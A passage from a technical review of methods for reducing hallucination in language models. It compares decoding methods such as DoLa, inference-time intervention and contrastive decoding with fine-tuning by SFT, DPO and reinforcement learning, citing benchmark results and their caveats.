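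At each token, DoLa compares the last layer's distribution with those of a set of candidate layers and picks the candidate that differs most. The measure of difference is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric distance between two probability distributions. Each token that passes the plausibility constraint then gets the score

log P(token, last layer) − log P(token, chosen earlier layer)

and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Suppose "Seattle" has 45% in both layers, while "Olympia" rises from 10% to 40%. Ordinary greedy decoding picks "Seattle". The ratios of late to early probability are 1 and 4, so if only these two tokens pass the constraint, DoLa gives "Olympia" 80%.

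The method assumes that facts emerge late in the network. Chuang and colleagues examined a single LLaMA-7B answer about the first Nigerian to win a Nobel Prize. The predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last few layers, whereas those for words like "was" and "the" had settled by the middle layers.

On TruthfulQA, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both truthful and informative by 12 to 17 points in four sizes of LLaMA. A refusal such as "I have no comment" counts as truthful but uninformative on this benchmark, which complicates the result. The largest gain was for the 33-billion-parameter model:

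| LLaMA-33B on TruthfulQA | Truthful | Informative | Both | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 62.5% | 69.0% | 31.7% | 38.1% |
| Contrast with the smaller LLaMA-7B | 81.5% | 45.0% | 36.7% | 62.7% |
| DoLa | 56.4% | 92.4% | 49.1% | 8.2% |

With DoLa, this model gave fewer truthful answers, but its combined score rose because it refused far less often. Contrasting the model with a smaller one instead made the output more truthful, mostly by producing more refusals. The LLaMA-7B results are better evidence for DoLa, because that model rarely refused in the first place and its truthful answers still rose from 30.4% to 42.1%.

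Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, reran DoLa, mostly on models without instruction tuning. They used multiple-choice questions, which are scored by comparing the probabilities the model gives to prewritten answers. On a TruthfulQA measure that allows several correct options, DoLa raised LLaMA-7B from 40.4% to 56.5% and Mistral-7B from 48.0% to 56.3%. Choosing the earlier layer by its attention pattern brought LLaMA-7B to 62.8%. On FACTOR, where the model picks the factual continuation of a longer text, the changes were much smaller, and LLaMA-65B's score on the Wikipedia part fell from 72.1% to 70.4%. DoLa took about 1.24 times as long as ordinary decoding. These results confirm that DoLa changes how such models rank answers, but Sakai and colleagues did not test whether it improves the answers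 the models write themselves.

### Shifting internal activations

*Inference-Time Intervention* (ITI, 2023) acts earlier in the computation. Each layer of a network contains attention heads, small units that carry information from one token's position to another. *Inference-Time Intervention* starts from questions with answers labelled true or false, and uses them to find heads whose activity differs between the two. For each selected head, the method finds a direction θ in the space of activations that points from false towards true, and shifts the head's output x along it at every token:

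x′ = x + α × σ × θ

The factor σ is how much the head's activity usually varies along that direction, and α sets the strength. ITI changes the computation that produces the logits but not the selection rule, so Wang and colleagues classify it separately. Like the decoding methods, though, it works while the model is writing and doesn't change the weights.

ITI raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a lightly instruction-tuned LLaMA model, from 32.5% to 65.1% on TruthfulQA. The method needs access to the model's activations, so customers who can use a model only through a company's interface cannot apply it. It also needs labelled answers. The version that Chuang and colleagues compared with DoLa used labelled answers from TruthfulQA itself, which gave it an advantage on that benchmark.

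### Searching with a knowledge classifier

The methods so far judge one token at a time, but a sentence often becomes unsupported only several words later. Choi, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *KCTS*, combined the language model with a classifier f that estimates whether a text y is grounded in a piece of source text k. The aim is to find the text that maximizes

P(y | x) × f(y, k)

where x is the prompt. The simplest approach applies this product to each token. Suppose an answer begins "Vitamin D", and the model gives "reduces" 60% and "does" 30%. If the classifier expects the answer to end up grounded with probability 0.3 after "reduces" and 0.8 after "does", the products are 0.18 and 0.24. The system writes "does", which can lead to "does not significantly reduce flu risk overall".

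A classifier can easily be wrong about a sentence that has barely started. KCTS (knowledge-constrained tree search) therefore explores possible continuations before it commits to a token. The search algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the text so far, it moves down a tree of possible next tokens, at each step taking the token with the highest value of V/n + c × P × √N / (1 + n). V/n is the average groundedness score found after that token, n the number of visits to it, N the number of visits to the token before it, P its probability under the language model, and c a constant. The second term favours likely tokens that the search has hardly explored.
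2. At the end of the branch, it adds the model's likeliest next tokens.
3. The classifier scores the unfinished text.
4. The algorithm passes this score back up the branch and updates the averages.

After a fixed number of rounds, the system writes the most visited token and begins again.

Ordinary fact-checking classifiers check finished texts, so Choi and colleagues trained theirs to find where an unfinished text goes wrong. They labelled each token 1 if it came before the first hallucinated token and 0 otherwise. They generated the training examples automatically, for instance by cutting off a good response and having a model continue it from the wrong source text with highly random sampling.

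KCTS did better than earlier classifier-guided methods at dialogue and summarization, and better than ChatGPT on some measures. However, to choose each token, it has to run both the language model and the classifier once per round of search. The experiments also supplied the correct source text each time, whereas a real system would have to retrieve it and might retrieve the wrong passage.

### What remains on instruction-tuned models?

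Most of the large early gains came from models that had little or no instruction tuning. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) tested 15 decoding and prompting methods on five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using three benchmarks. It does not cover every combination, and its most complete results are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TruthfulQA. The score is the share of answers that a judge model, Llama-3.3-70B, marked as both truthful and informative. Greedy decoding scored 61.1% on all 817 questions, far above the 26.9% that Chuang and colleagues measured for LLaMA-7B, though with a different judge.

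Each difference in the table is from greedy decoding on the same questions.

| Method | Questions | Greedy | With method | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 0.3 | 817 | 61.1% | 62.1% | +1.0 | −1.5 to +3.5 |
| DoLa, best of 7 settings | 200 | 61.0% | 60.0% | −1.0 | – |
| Contrastive decoding | 100 | 59.0% | 57.0% | −2.0 | – |
| ITI, best of 4 settings | 100 | 58.0% | 56.0% | −2.0 | – |
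| TRACE-LD, a learned adapter | 817 | 61.1% | 59.1% | −2.0 | −4.9 to +1.1 |
| Self-critique prompt | 817 | 61.1% | 64.1% | +3.1 | +0.5 to +5.6 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 200 | 61.0% | 73.0% | +12.0 | – |
| Chain-of-thought, "fact-checker" prompt | 817 | 61.1% | 80.2% | +19.1 | +15.7 to +22.5 |

Temperature controls how random the sampling is. The system divides the logits by the temperature before the softmax, so values below 1 make the most likely tokens even more likely. Adjusting it adds almost no computation, and none of the more elaborate decoding methods did better.

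The comparison is weaker for DoLa, ITI and contrastive decoding than for the adapter. Sun wrote new versions of DoLa and ITI because the official DoLa code does not run on Llama 3. The small samples are a bigger problem. On the first 100 questions, the adapter's difference from greedy decoding was −4.0 points, with an interval from −13.0 to +5.0, so a two-point loss on 100 questions is weak evidence of whether a method helps or hurts. A gain as large as DoLa's earlier 12 points still looks unlikely, because all seven settings scored between one and three points below greedy decoding.

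Contrastive decoding again made the model more cautious. When Sun raised the strength of the contrast from 0.1 to 2.0, the share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42%, while the share of truthful answers stayed between 84% and 93%. Most settings were tested on only 50 questions, but the result resembles that for LLaMA-33B, where contrast with a smaller model led it to refuse 62.7% of questions.

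The adapter, TRACE-LD, is a small network that learns corrections to the logits from 512 pairs of answers. It replaced the greedy choice at 15% of positions, but about half of these changes were to function words, so they were poorly targeted at facts. On HaluEval, a second question-answering benchmark, it lost 5.8 points (interval −9.2 to −2.4). An earlier version had gained 7.5 points on TruthfulQA, but 27% of the test questions had been in its training data. It is unclear whether this overlap contributed to the gain, because the two versions also differed in other ways and a separate experiment found no benefit from such overlap.

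Sun suggests that instruction tuning may already provide much of the benefit of adjusting the output probabilities, which would fit the small gains Shi and colleagues found for FLAN-T5. Neither study tests this by applying the methods to the same model before and after tuning. A further question is whether decoding methods help a model trained specifically for factuality.

Prompting did much better, though its results also varied. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, chain-of-thought raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 75.6% to 81.2%. A version limited to 64 tokens gained 14 points on TruthfulQA with answers less than half as long as the greedy ones, so length alone doesn't explain the benefit. The "fact-checker" prompt tells the model to examine common beliefs, which is very close to telling it what TruthfulQA tests, so its 19-point gain is probably larger than it would be on other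 benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, chain-of-thought scored 16 points above greedy decoding on TriviaQA but slightly below it on TruthfulQA, though Sun has no record of the sample sizes.

Sun also combined a prompt with a decoding change. On the same 200 questions, chain-of-thought with a temperature of 0.3 gained 14.0 points, compared with 12.0 for the standard chain-of-thought prompt. Without the prompt, sampling at 0.3 gained 1.0 point over greedy decoding on the full benchmark and 2.0 on the first 100 questions. The two gains therefore seem roughly additive, but the combination beat the prompt alone by four answers out of 200, which could easily be chance.

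### When a different judge reverses the result

For the self-critique result, the model wrote an answer and then revised it. Sun later had two other judge models mark the same stored answers:

| Judge | Greedy | After self-critique | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.1% | 64.1% | +3.1 | +0.5 to +5.6 |
| Qwen-235B | 50.9% | 53.6% | +2.7 | +0.1 to +5.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4% | 35.5% | −3.9 | −6.5 to −1.5 |

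The answers are the same in every row, but the method improves the model according to two judges and harms it according to the third. The disagreement comes almost entirely from the 408 revisions that were longer than the original answer, where the differences were +7.1, +4.2 and −7.4 points. No judge found a clear difference on the 382 shorter revisions.

The comparison was unfair because Sun's program allowed 128 tokens for the first answer and 256 for the revision, and 595 of the 817 first answers stopped in mid-sentence. One judge may have rewarded the revisions for being complete. Another may have marked them down because a longer answer contains more claims that could be false, and one false claim makes an answer untruthful under Sun's marking rules. Without human marks, we can't tell which judge is right. Until someone repeats the test with equal limits, a three-point gain from self-critique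 is not good evidence that it makes answers more accurate.

The adapter's result is more stable. Its difference from greedy decoding ranged from −2.3 to +1.0 points across the three judges and a repeat run of the first judge, and every interval included zero. Only the Llama judge scored chain-of-thought's 12-point gain on TruthfulQA, and the other judges can't check it because the answer texts no longer exist. At least some of the gain is probably real, because it is four times as large as the one that reversed and TriviaQA's short factual answers leave a judge less room for interpretation.

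### Contrastive decoding in models that read images

Some language models also take images as input, and they often describe objects that are not there. Contrastive decoding became a popular remedy. It runs the model on the original input and on a degraded version, then subtracts the second set of logits from the first. The predictions from the degraded input should be mostly guesswork, so subtracting them should leave the predictions that are based on the image. VCD (visual contrastive decoding) adds noise to the image, ICD puts a misleading instruction in the prompt, and SID keeps only the parts of the image that are least relevant to the model.

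Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argued that this reasoning does not explain the improvements. The usual test, POPE, asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and the right answer is "yes" half the time. On one set of questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" 39.2% of the time with greedy decoding. VCD raised this to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On a harder set, the model already answered "yes" too often (54.0%). VCD raised this to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%. Adding "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt gave gains comparable to those of contrastive decoding, although it does nothing to improve the model's processing of the image.

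The plausibility constraint was a second source of misleading gains. When asked whether a picture contained a cell phone, LLaVA gave the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling gets this wrong about once in 11 attempts. A constraint with β = 0.1 removes every token with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, here 9.12%, which leaves only "no". Sampling then gives the same answer as greedy decoding, and researchers who compare contrastive decoding with plain sampling will mistakenly credit the contrast with the improvement.

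In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether the contrast pushed LLaVA's false "yes" answers to POPE questions towards "no" more than its true ones. VCD's score for separating false answers from true ones was 0.523, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the contrast pushed 96.5% of the false answers further towards "yes". Adding the best constant to the "yes" score on every question gave 86.9% accuracy, which was higher than greedy decoding (85.5%) and all three contrastive methods.

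The results were much the same when the models described images freely. The table gives the percentage of captions that mention an object not in the image, so lower is better.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Plausibility constraint alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
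| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding was best for every model. Replacing VCD's contrast with random noise of similar size lowered LLaVA's figure from 57.2 to 51.4, so the contrast did worse than noise. Some text results have a similar weakness. Shi and colleagues used sampling for their summaries, both with and without context-aware decoding. If the logits without the document were all equal, their formula with α = 0.5 would only multiply the logits with the document by 1.5, equivalent to lowering the temperature to 0.67. Some of the gain in summaries may therefore come from less random sampling. The question-answering results don't have this problem, because that comparison used greedy decoding throughout.

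Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, judged some of the methods more favourably. They showed models 2,000 images, each with five objects to choose from, so a general bias towards "yes" could not help. For each question, they measured whether the contrast raised the logit of the real object by more than those of the absent ones, before any plausibility constraint was applied. They also tested AvisC, which alters the model's internal representation of the image according to its attention. The table shows the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions with one right answer.

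| Method | Contrast favours the real object | Accuracy, α = 1 | Accuracy, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | 71.1% | 71.1% |
| VCD | 41.6% of questions | 69.2% | 63.3% |
| ICD | 93.6% | 77.5% | 83.2% |
| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% | 77.2% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 87.2% |

A stronger contrast improves accuracy when the contrast nearly always favors the correct answer, but lowers it when the contrast often doesn't. Across four models and two question formats, VCD never improved accuracy, while SID and AvisC improved it every time. ICD was unreliable and cut one model's accuracy from 21.8% to 12.8%.

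All three studies thus find that VCD does not do what its designers intended. Their results on SID are compatible, although they seem to disagree. Bendre and colleagues found that SID pushed LLaVA towards "yes" by 3.11 units on average when the object was present and by 1.61 when it was absent. On a yes-or-no question, SID therefore increases both true and false "yes" answers. When the model chooses among several objects, only the difference between the two pushes matters, and it favours the object that is present. The evidence is strongest for AvisC. On POPE, it raised correct "yes" answers from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered false ones from 8.1% to 7.0%, and a general shift towards either answer can't do both. Bendre and colleagues did not test AvisC.

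If different contrasts correct different errors, combining them should help. *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Lee, Tsai and Chiu, 2024) compared contrasts with four degraded inputs: a noisy image, no image at all, a low-resolution copy, and a copy with the object in question inserted by an editing program. The four contrasts corrected largely different errors. The paper then combined them, giving more weight to those where the model was less certain of its prediction from the degraded input. Accuracy below is an average over three models and two yes-or-no benchmarks.

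| Contrast | Accuracy | Gain over no contrast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | – |
| Noisy image | 81.0% | +2.5 |
| No image | 82.1% | +3.6 |
| Low resolution | 82.4% | +3.9 |
| Inserted object | 81.4% | +2.9 |
| Noisy image + no image | 82.6% | +4.1 |
| All four | 83.3% | +4.8 |

Using all four contrasts together scores only 0.9 points above the best single contrast, although their separate gains add up to 12.9 points. For the noisy-image and no-image contrasts, results are available for neither, each alone and both. Using both scores 0.5 points above the better of the two, but the combined gain is 2.0 points less than the sum of their separate gains (an interaction of −2.0). If each contrast had removed the same share of errors with or without the other, the pair would have reached about 84.2%, so having fewer errors left to correct explains only a small part of the shortfall.

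The low overlap may also overstate how well the contrasts complement each other. A model shown the inserted object nearly always answers "yes", so subtracting that prediction favours "no". Yin and colleagues found that noise favours "yes", at least for LLaVA. These opposite biases would correct different errors on a yes-or-no test and partly cancel when combined, even if neither contrast helped the model recognize what is in the image.

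## What does fine-tuning on examples and preferences change?

Decoding methods helped most on models with little or no instruction tuning, perhaps because training had already made similar corrections in the other models. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it can do things that no prompt or decoding rule can, such as storing a new fact. It can also make the model worse at recalling facts that it could recall before.

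### The two objectives

SFT uses pairs of a prompt x and an example answer y. Its objective, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write it in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, is to minimize the average of

−log π(y | x)

where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to the whole example answer. If the model gives "Jane" 40%, that token adds −ln 0.4 = 0.92 to the loss, and raising it to 70% cuts this to 0.36. The formula takes no account of whether the answer is true or whether the model could already recall it. SFT also never shows the model a bad answer to avoid.

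DPO does. It needs a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋ to each prompt, plus a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, minimize the average of

−log σ(β × [log(π(y₊ | x) / π_ref(y₊ | x)) − log(π(y₋ | x) / π_ref(y₋ | x))])

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). At the start the model equals the reference, so the bracket is 0, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one. The bracket becomes ln 4 = 1.39. With β = 1 the loss falls to 0.22, but with β = 0.1 it is still 0.63, so a small β lets training pull the model further from the reference. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round get the most weight. The reference is usually a model that has already been through SFT, which often precedes reinforcement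 learning too.

### New facts at the expense of old ones

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test of the common conjecture that SFT on unfamiliar facts makes a model hallucinate more. They used ten different prompts to collect 170 answers to each question from Google's PaLM 2-S, and classed a fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions outside the training data.

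The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When training stopped after five to ten passes through the data, it had learned few of the unknown facts, and they did little harm. After 50 passes, it had learned them all. A model trained only on unknown facts scored 37.5% at the early stop and 25.8% after 50 passes. Over the same period, its score on test questions that the original model had consistently answered correctly fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Across the datasets, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts learned.

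Known facts were useful training material, but facts that the model recalled only under some prompts worked better than those it always recalled, giving 43.6% at the early stop compared with 40.5%. SFT seems better at making existing knowledge easier to recall than at adding to it.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, compared three explanations for why learning new facts can damage a model's knowledge of old ones. The model might learn a habit of answering whether or not it knows, it might run out of storage, or new facts might interfere with similar old ones. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B which countries invented places were in. Some places had names built from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Learning a million facts about places with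 the realistic names lowered accuracy on known facts by 39 points. With random identifiers, the loss never exceeded 4 points, although the model learned the new facts completely in both cases. With 10,000 facts, the loss rose with the names' similarity to real city names, from 2.1 points at the lowest of four levels to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points at the others.

A simplified model of memory accounts for this pattern. Let k be the network's internal vector for a subject and u_y the output vector for an answer y. If a training step of size η teaches the model the answer a for a new subject, the score of answer y for an old subject changes by about

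η × ⟨u_y, u_a − ū⟩ × ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

where ū is the average output vector under the model's current predictions and ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece, in proportion to how similar the vectors for Bergadena and Milan are. A random identifier has little overlap with Milan.

Kaplan and colleagues propose self-distillation as a remedy, which limits changes in the model's predictions. They first train the model for one pass on known facts to teach it the question format, then freeze a copy as the teacher. They then train the model, now the student, on the full data with an added penalty for the difference (KL divergence) between the teacher's and the student's token probabilities. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-1.5B after training on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown real facts.

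| Training method | New facts learned | Known facts outside the training data |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on known facts only | – | 95.8% |
| Standard SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA (small added matrices), best setting | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| SFT of attention weights only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Standard SFT lost about 15 points from its peak of 93%, and self-distillation lost about 2. Training only the attention weights also protected old facts, but mainly by preventing the model from learning new ones. Two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters behaved similarly, ending at about 85% with standard SFT and 95% with self-distillation.

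The evidence from ordinary instruction data is weaker. Accuracy on known facts after training on 15,000 Alpaca examples was 79.5% with standard SFT and 85.2% with self-distillation, a difference of 13 questions out of 229. Standard SFT had reached 86.9% after three of its five passes, so stopping earlier would have avoided the drop in accuracy.

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that training a model on facts it doesn't know weakens its attention to the name in the question, and that the damage spreads most between similarly worded questions. The harm was greatest when the model knew none of the training examples of one kind, such as the subjects people studied at university. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored much of the attention and accuracy.

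### Teaching a model when to abstain

Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts that the model had known, so their results don't rule out that SFT also teaches models to guess when they don't know. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that it does in *Stick to What You Know*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on three versions of the same instruction data, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied only which factual claims remained in the answers. The model then wrote 500 short biographies.

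| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

Each training run included the same number of refusals, but the model hardly ever refused unless the other examples contained only facts it knew. Training on confident statements of unknown facts apparently keeps the model from learning to refuse. The answers with no known claims were also somewhat shorter, which may have affected the results in that row.

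Becker and colleagues' method, Recall Rewrite, builds such data by having a stronger model split each example answer into claims and write five questions about each claim. The model to be trained answers every question twice. If it can't recall a claim consistently, the stronger model removes the claim from the example, or replaces the whole answer with a refusal if too little remains.

On the biographies, this raised FActScore, the average share of a response's claims that Wikipedia supports, from 34.1 with standard SFT to 76.4. However, this version of the score counts a refusal as 100% supported, and refusals rose from 4 to 252. Excluding refusals, the score rose from about 34 to 52, judging by the published figures, and some of that rise may come from the model refusing to write about the least-known people. Supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561, and unsupported claims fell from about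 9,000 to 2,000. This is better for readers who don't check claims, but worse for those who want as many leads as possible.

Relabelling examples is simpler. When Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Across all questions, right answers fell from 43% to 36% and wrong ones from 57% to 22%. Abstaining at random on the same number of questions would have left only 25% right. With the relabelled data, long training also no longer lowered accuracy on answered questions, which was the same after 50 passes.

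*KARL* (2026) points out that developers have to rebuild these labels for each new model, because each has learned different things. Learning to refuse on one kind of error also may not transfer to another. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) trained models to refuse questions on which their errors had little connection to what they had learned about the subject. A LLaMA model then refused 82% of new questions of that kind, but only 28% of those where it associated the subject with a wrong answer. Training directly on the second kind raised this only to 33%.

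Preference tuning can also change how often a model abstains. Becker and colleagues compared the public SFT version of OLMo 3 7B with the public version further trained with DPO. Refusals on the biographies rose from 9 to 200, and the share of supported claims in the biographies the model did write rose from 30.7% to 45.7%. Unlike Recall Rewrite, DPO also increased the number of supported claims, from 4,638 to 5,230. But the supported share fell slightly on a second benchmark with less famous subjects.

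### Teaching a model to use its sources

Fine-tuning can also make a model rely more on the documents in its prompt, so it doesn't have to store their contents. *Context-DPO* (2024) did this with preference pairs. *TrueBrief* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) did the same for summaries, using a good summary as the preferred answer and inserting errors to make the rejected one.

DPO raised faithfulness to the source from 0.72 to 0.77 for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, while SFT raised it to 0.73. At 7 billion parameters, the untuned model already scored 0.95, and both methods reached 0.96. For the smallest model, the gain from DPO depended on the errors in the rejected summaries. When these errors were only false names and figures, the model scored 0.71, no better than without training. The gain appeared when some rejected summaries also contained unsupported sentences.

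Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026), in *RAGognizer*, trained the model to recognize its own unsupported words. They attached a small network, the detector, to a middle layer and minimized

text loss + λ × detection loss

with λ = 1. The text loss is the SFT objective. The detection loss measures how well the detector predicts whether each token is hallucinated. Training adjusts the model through added LoRA matrices as well as the detector, so the model's internal activity has to separate supported from unsupported words. Afterwards it writes in the ordinary way, and no step filters its answers.

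The test questions concern facts that Wikipedia documented after May 2024, too late for Llama-2-7B-Chat to have learned them. Half the prompts contain the passage with the answer, and the other half contain only similar passages. A hallucination here is content that the passages don't support. The refusal rates below are calculated from the published totals.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Untuned | Text tuning only | Text and detector |
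|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations, all prompts | 56.98% | 43.83% | 13.29% |
| Hallucinations, answer present | 43.02% | 60.89% | 15.53% |
| Hallucinations, answer absent | 70.94% | 26.78% | 11.06% |
| Refusals, answer present | 10% | 58% | 4% |
| Refusals, answer absent | 36% | 75% | 87% |

Plain text tuning reduced hallucinations overall only by making the model refuse far too often, even when the input contained the answer. With the detector, the model refused mostly when it should. This comparison suggests that detection adds a great deal to text tuning, but the training text probably differed as well, because text tuning used reference answers while the joint objective applies both losses to responses labelled for hallucination. There is also no result for the detection loss alone, which is needed to calculate the combination's gain over its better component.

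Llama-2-7B-Chat dates from 2023 and is a weak baseline. On the same benchmark, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a smaller model from 2025, hallucinated in 5.57% of cases before training and 3.59% after. Ridder and colleagues did not test text tuning alone on Qwen3, and its pretraining data may have included some of the 2024 facts. For a developer using a current model, the gain should be closer to 2 percentage points than to 44.

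### When preferences conflict with accuracy

DPO reinforces whichever answers are labelled as preferred, including false ones. When a model is asked for the capital of Australia, an annotator might prefer a fluent answer about Sydney, "its largest and most iconic city", to the single word "Canberra". *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard DPO on general preference data increased hallucination in five of seven instruction-tuned models.

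F-DPO, a modified version of DPO, swaps the labels when only the preferred answer contains a hallucination. It also subtracts a constant from the bracket in the DPO formula when only the rejected answer contains one, so that training keeps raising the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected answer's. Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate fell from 42.4% to 30.2% with standard DPO and to 8.4% with F-DPO. F-DPO beat standard DPO on all seven models, but Gemma-2-2B still hallucinated more after F-DPO than before it (11.6% against 9.8%). GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and judged the results, so some of the improvement may reflect that model's particular standards.

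Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) had already found in *FLAME* that more accurate training text can make a model less accurate. In a pilot with Llama-2 7B, biographies written with retrieval had a FActScore of 55.4, compared with 39.1 for the model's own. Using the retrieval-based biographies as the preferred answers in DPO lowered the model's score to 23.5, presumably because they contained facts the model hadn't learned. Using the best and worst of the model's own biographies as the preferred and rejected answers, as in the earlier method FactTune, raised its score from 39.1 to 41.6.

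For general instructions, Lin and colleagues tuned Llama-2 70B on two kinds of preference pair. In one kind, the preferred answer followed the instruction better, and in the other it had a larger share of correct claims. The win rates below are against the model tuned for instruction-following alone, which scores 50% by definition.

| DPO after ordinary SFT | Win rate | FActScore, biographies | Correct / false claims per biography |
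|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 44.7 | 21.1 / 26.8 |
| Instruction-following pairs | 50.0% | 42.3 | 24.6 / 35.0 |
| Factuality pairs | 40.8% | 47.1 | 19.8 / 23.9 |
| Both kinds | 51.7% | 44.9 | 23.7 / 30.3 |

Tuning for instruction-following produced longer answers with more correct claims but even more false ones. Tuning for factuality alone lost much of the improvement in instruction-following. Combining instruction-following pairs with factuality pairs improved both accuracy and instruction-following compared with instruction tuning alone, but achieved only about half the accuracy gain of factuality pairs alone.

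FLAME also changes the SFT step. For questions that call for facts, it replaces the human example answers with answers from the pretrained model, so that SFT introduces fewer unknown facts. Lin and colleagues tested this factual SFT and the mixed-pair DPO (factual DPO) separately and together. All four conditions in the next table include DPO for instruction-following. Alpaca Fact and FAVA are sets of varied factual requests.

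| FActScore | Neither | Factual DPO | Factual SFT | Both | Gain over best part | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 42.3 | 44.9 | 46.3 | 47.9 | +1.6 | −1.0 |
| Alpaca Fact | 41.6 | 45.0 | 43.9 | 48.7 | +3.7 | +1.4 |
| FAVA | 52.9 | 56.4 | 55.0 | 58.9 | +2.5 | +0.4 |

Using both interventions together helped more than using either alone on all three sets, and their gains roughly added. Shorter answers don't explain this, because the biographies written with both interventions had the most correct claims and the fewest false ones of the four conditions. Win rates stayed between 50% and 52%. But the sets have only 141 to 241 prompts. If scores for single responses have a standard deviation of about 20 points, each average has a standard error of 1.3 to 1.7 points, so the interactions between the interventions could easily be zero. Some benefit from combining them is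 still likely, because the results agree across all three sets.

The full recipe was still not the most accurate option for biographies. Factual SFT without DPO scored 49.5. The pretrained model with five examples in its prompt scored 53.1, but it made far fewer correct claims per biography (15.3 against 25.9).

It is also doubtful whether factual SFT works on other models. Becker and colleagues repeated that step with Qwen3 4B and found no gain over standard SFT. Factual SFT scored 33.4 on biographies, against 34.1 for standard SFT, and both scored 74.4 on the other benchmark. A smaller model's own answers probably contain too many errors to make good training examples. Removing the unsupported claims from those answers before training raised the scores to 39.9 and 78.3.

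## What does reinforcement learning with a factuality reward add?

SFT and DPO usually train on a fixed set of texts, which may contain facts the model lacks or errors it no longer makes. Reinforcement learning uses new answers that the model writes throughout training, and the developer steers the model mainly through the rule that scores them. A small change to that rule, such as giving more or fewer points for "I don't know", can produce a model that guesses at every question or one that answers almost none.

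### How GRPO turns scores into training

Most recent work on factuality rewards uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model samples a group of answers to the same question, often eight. A grader gives each answer i a reward rᵢ, which GRPO converts into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in answers with a negative advantage. A clipping rule limits how far one update can go. A penalty, equal to β times the KL divergence from a frozen copy of the starting model, is meant to keep the model from drifting too far from that copy.

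Only reward differences within a group count, so the same response can be reinforced for one question and discouraged for another. The table compares two reward rules on groups of four answers. The binary rule gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The three-valued rule instead gives 0 for abstaining.

| Sampled answers | Advantages, binary rule | Advantages, three-valued rule |
|---|---|---|
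| Right, abstain, wrong, wrong | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | +1.51, +0.30, −0.90, −0.90 |
| Right, right, abstain, abstain | +1, +1, −1, −1 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| Wrong, wrong, abstain, abstain | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| Four abstentions | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

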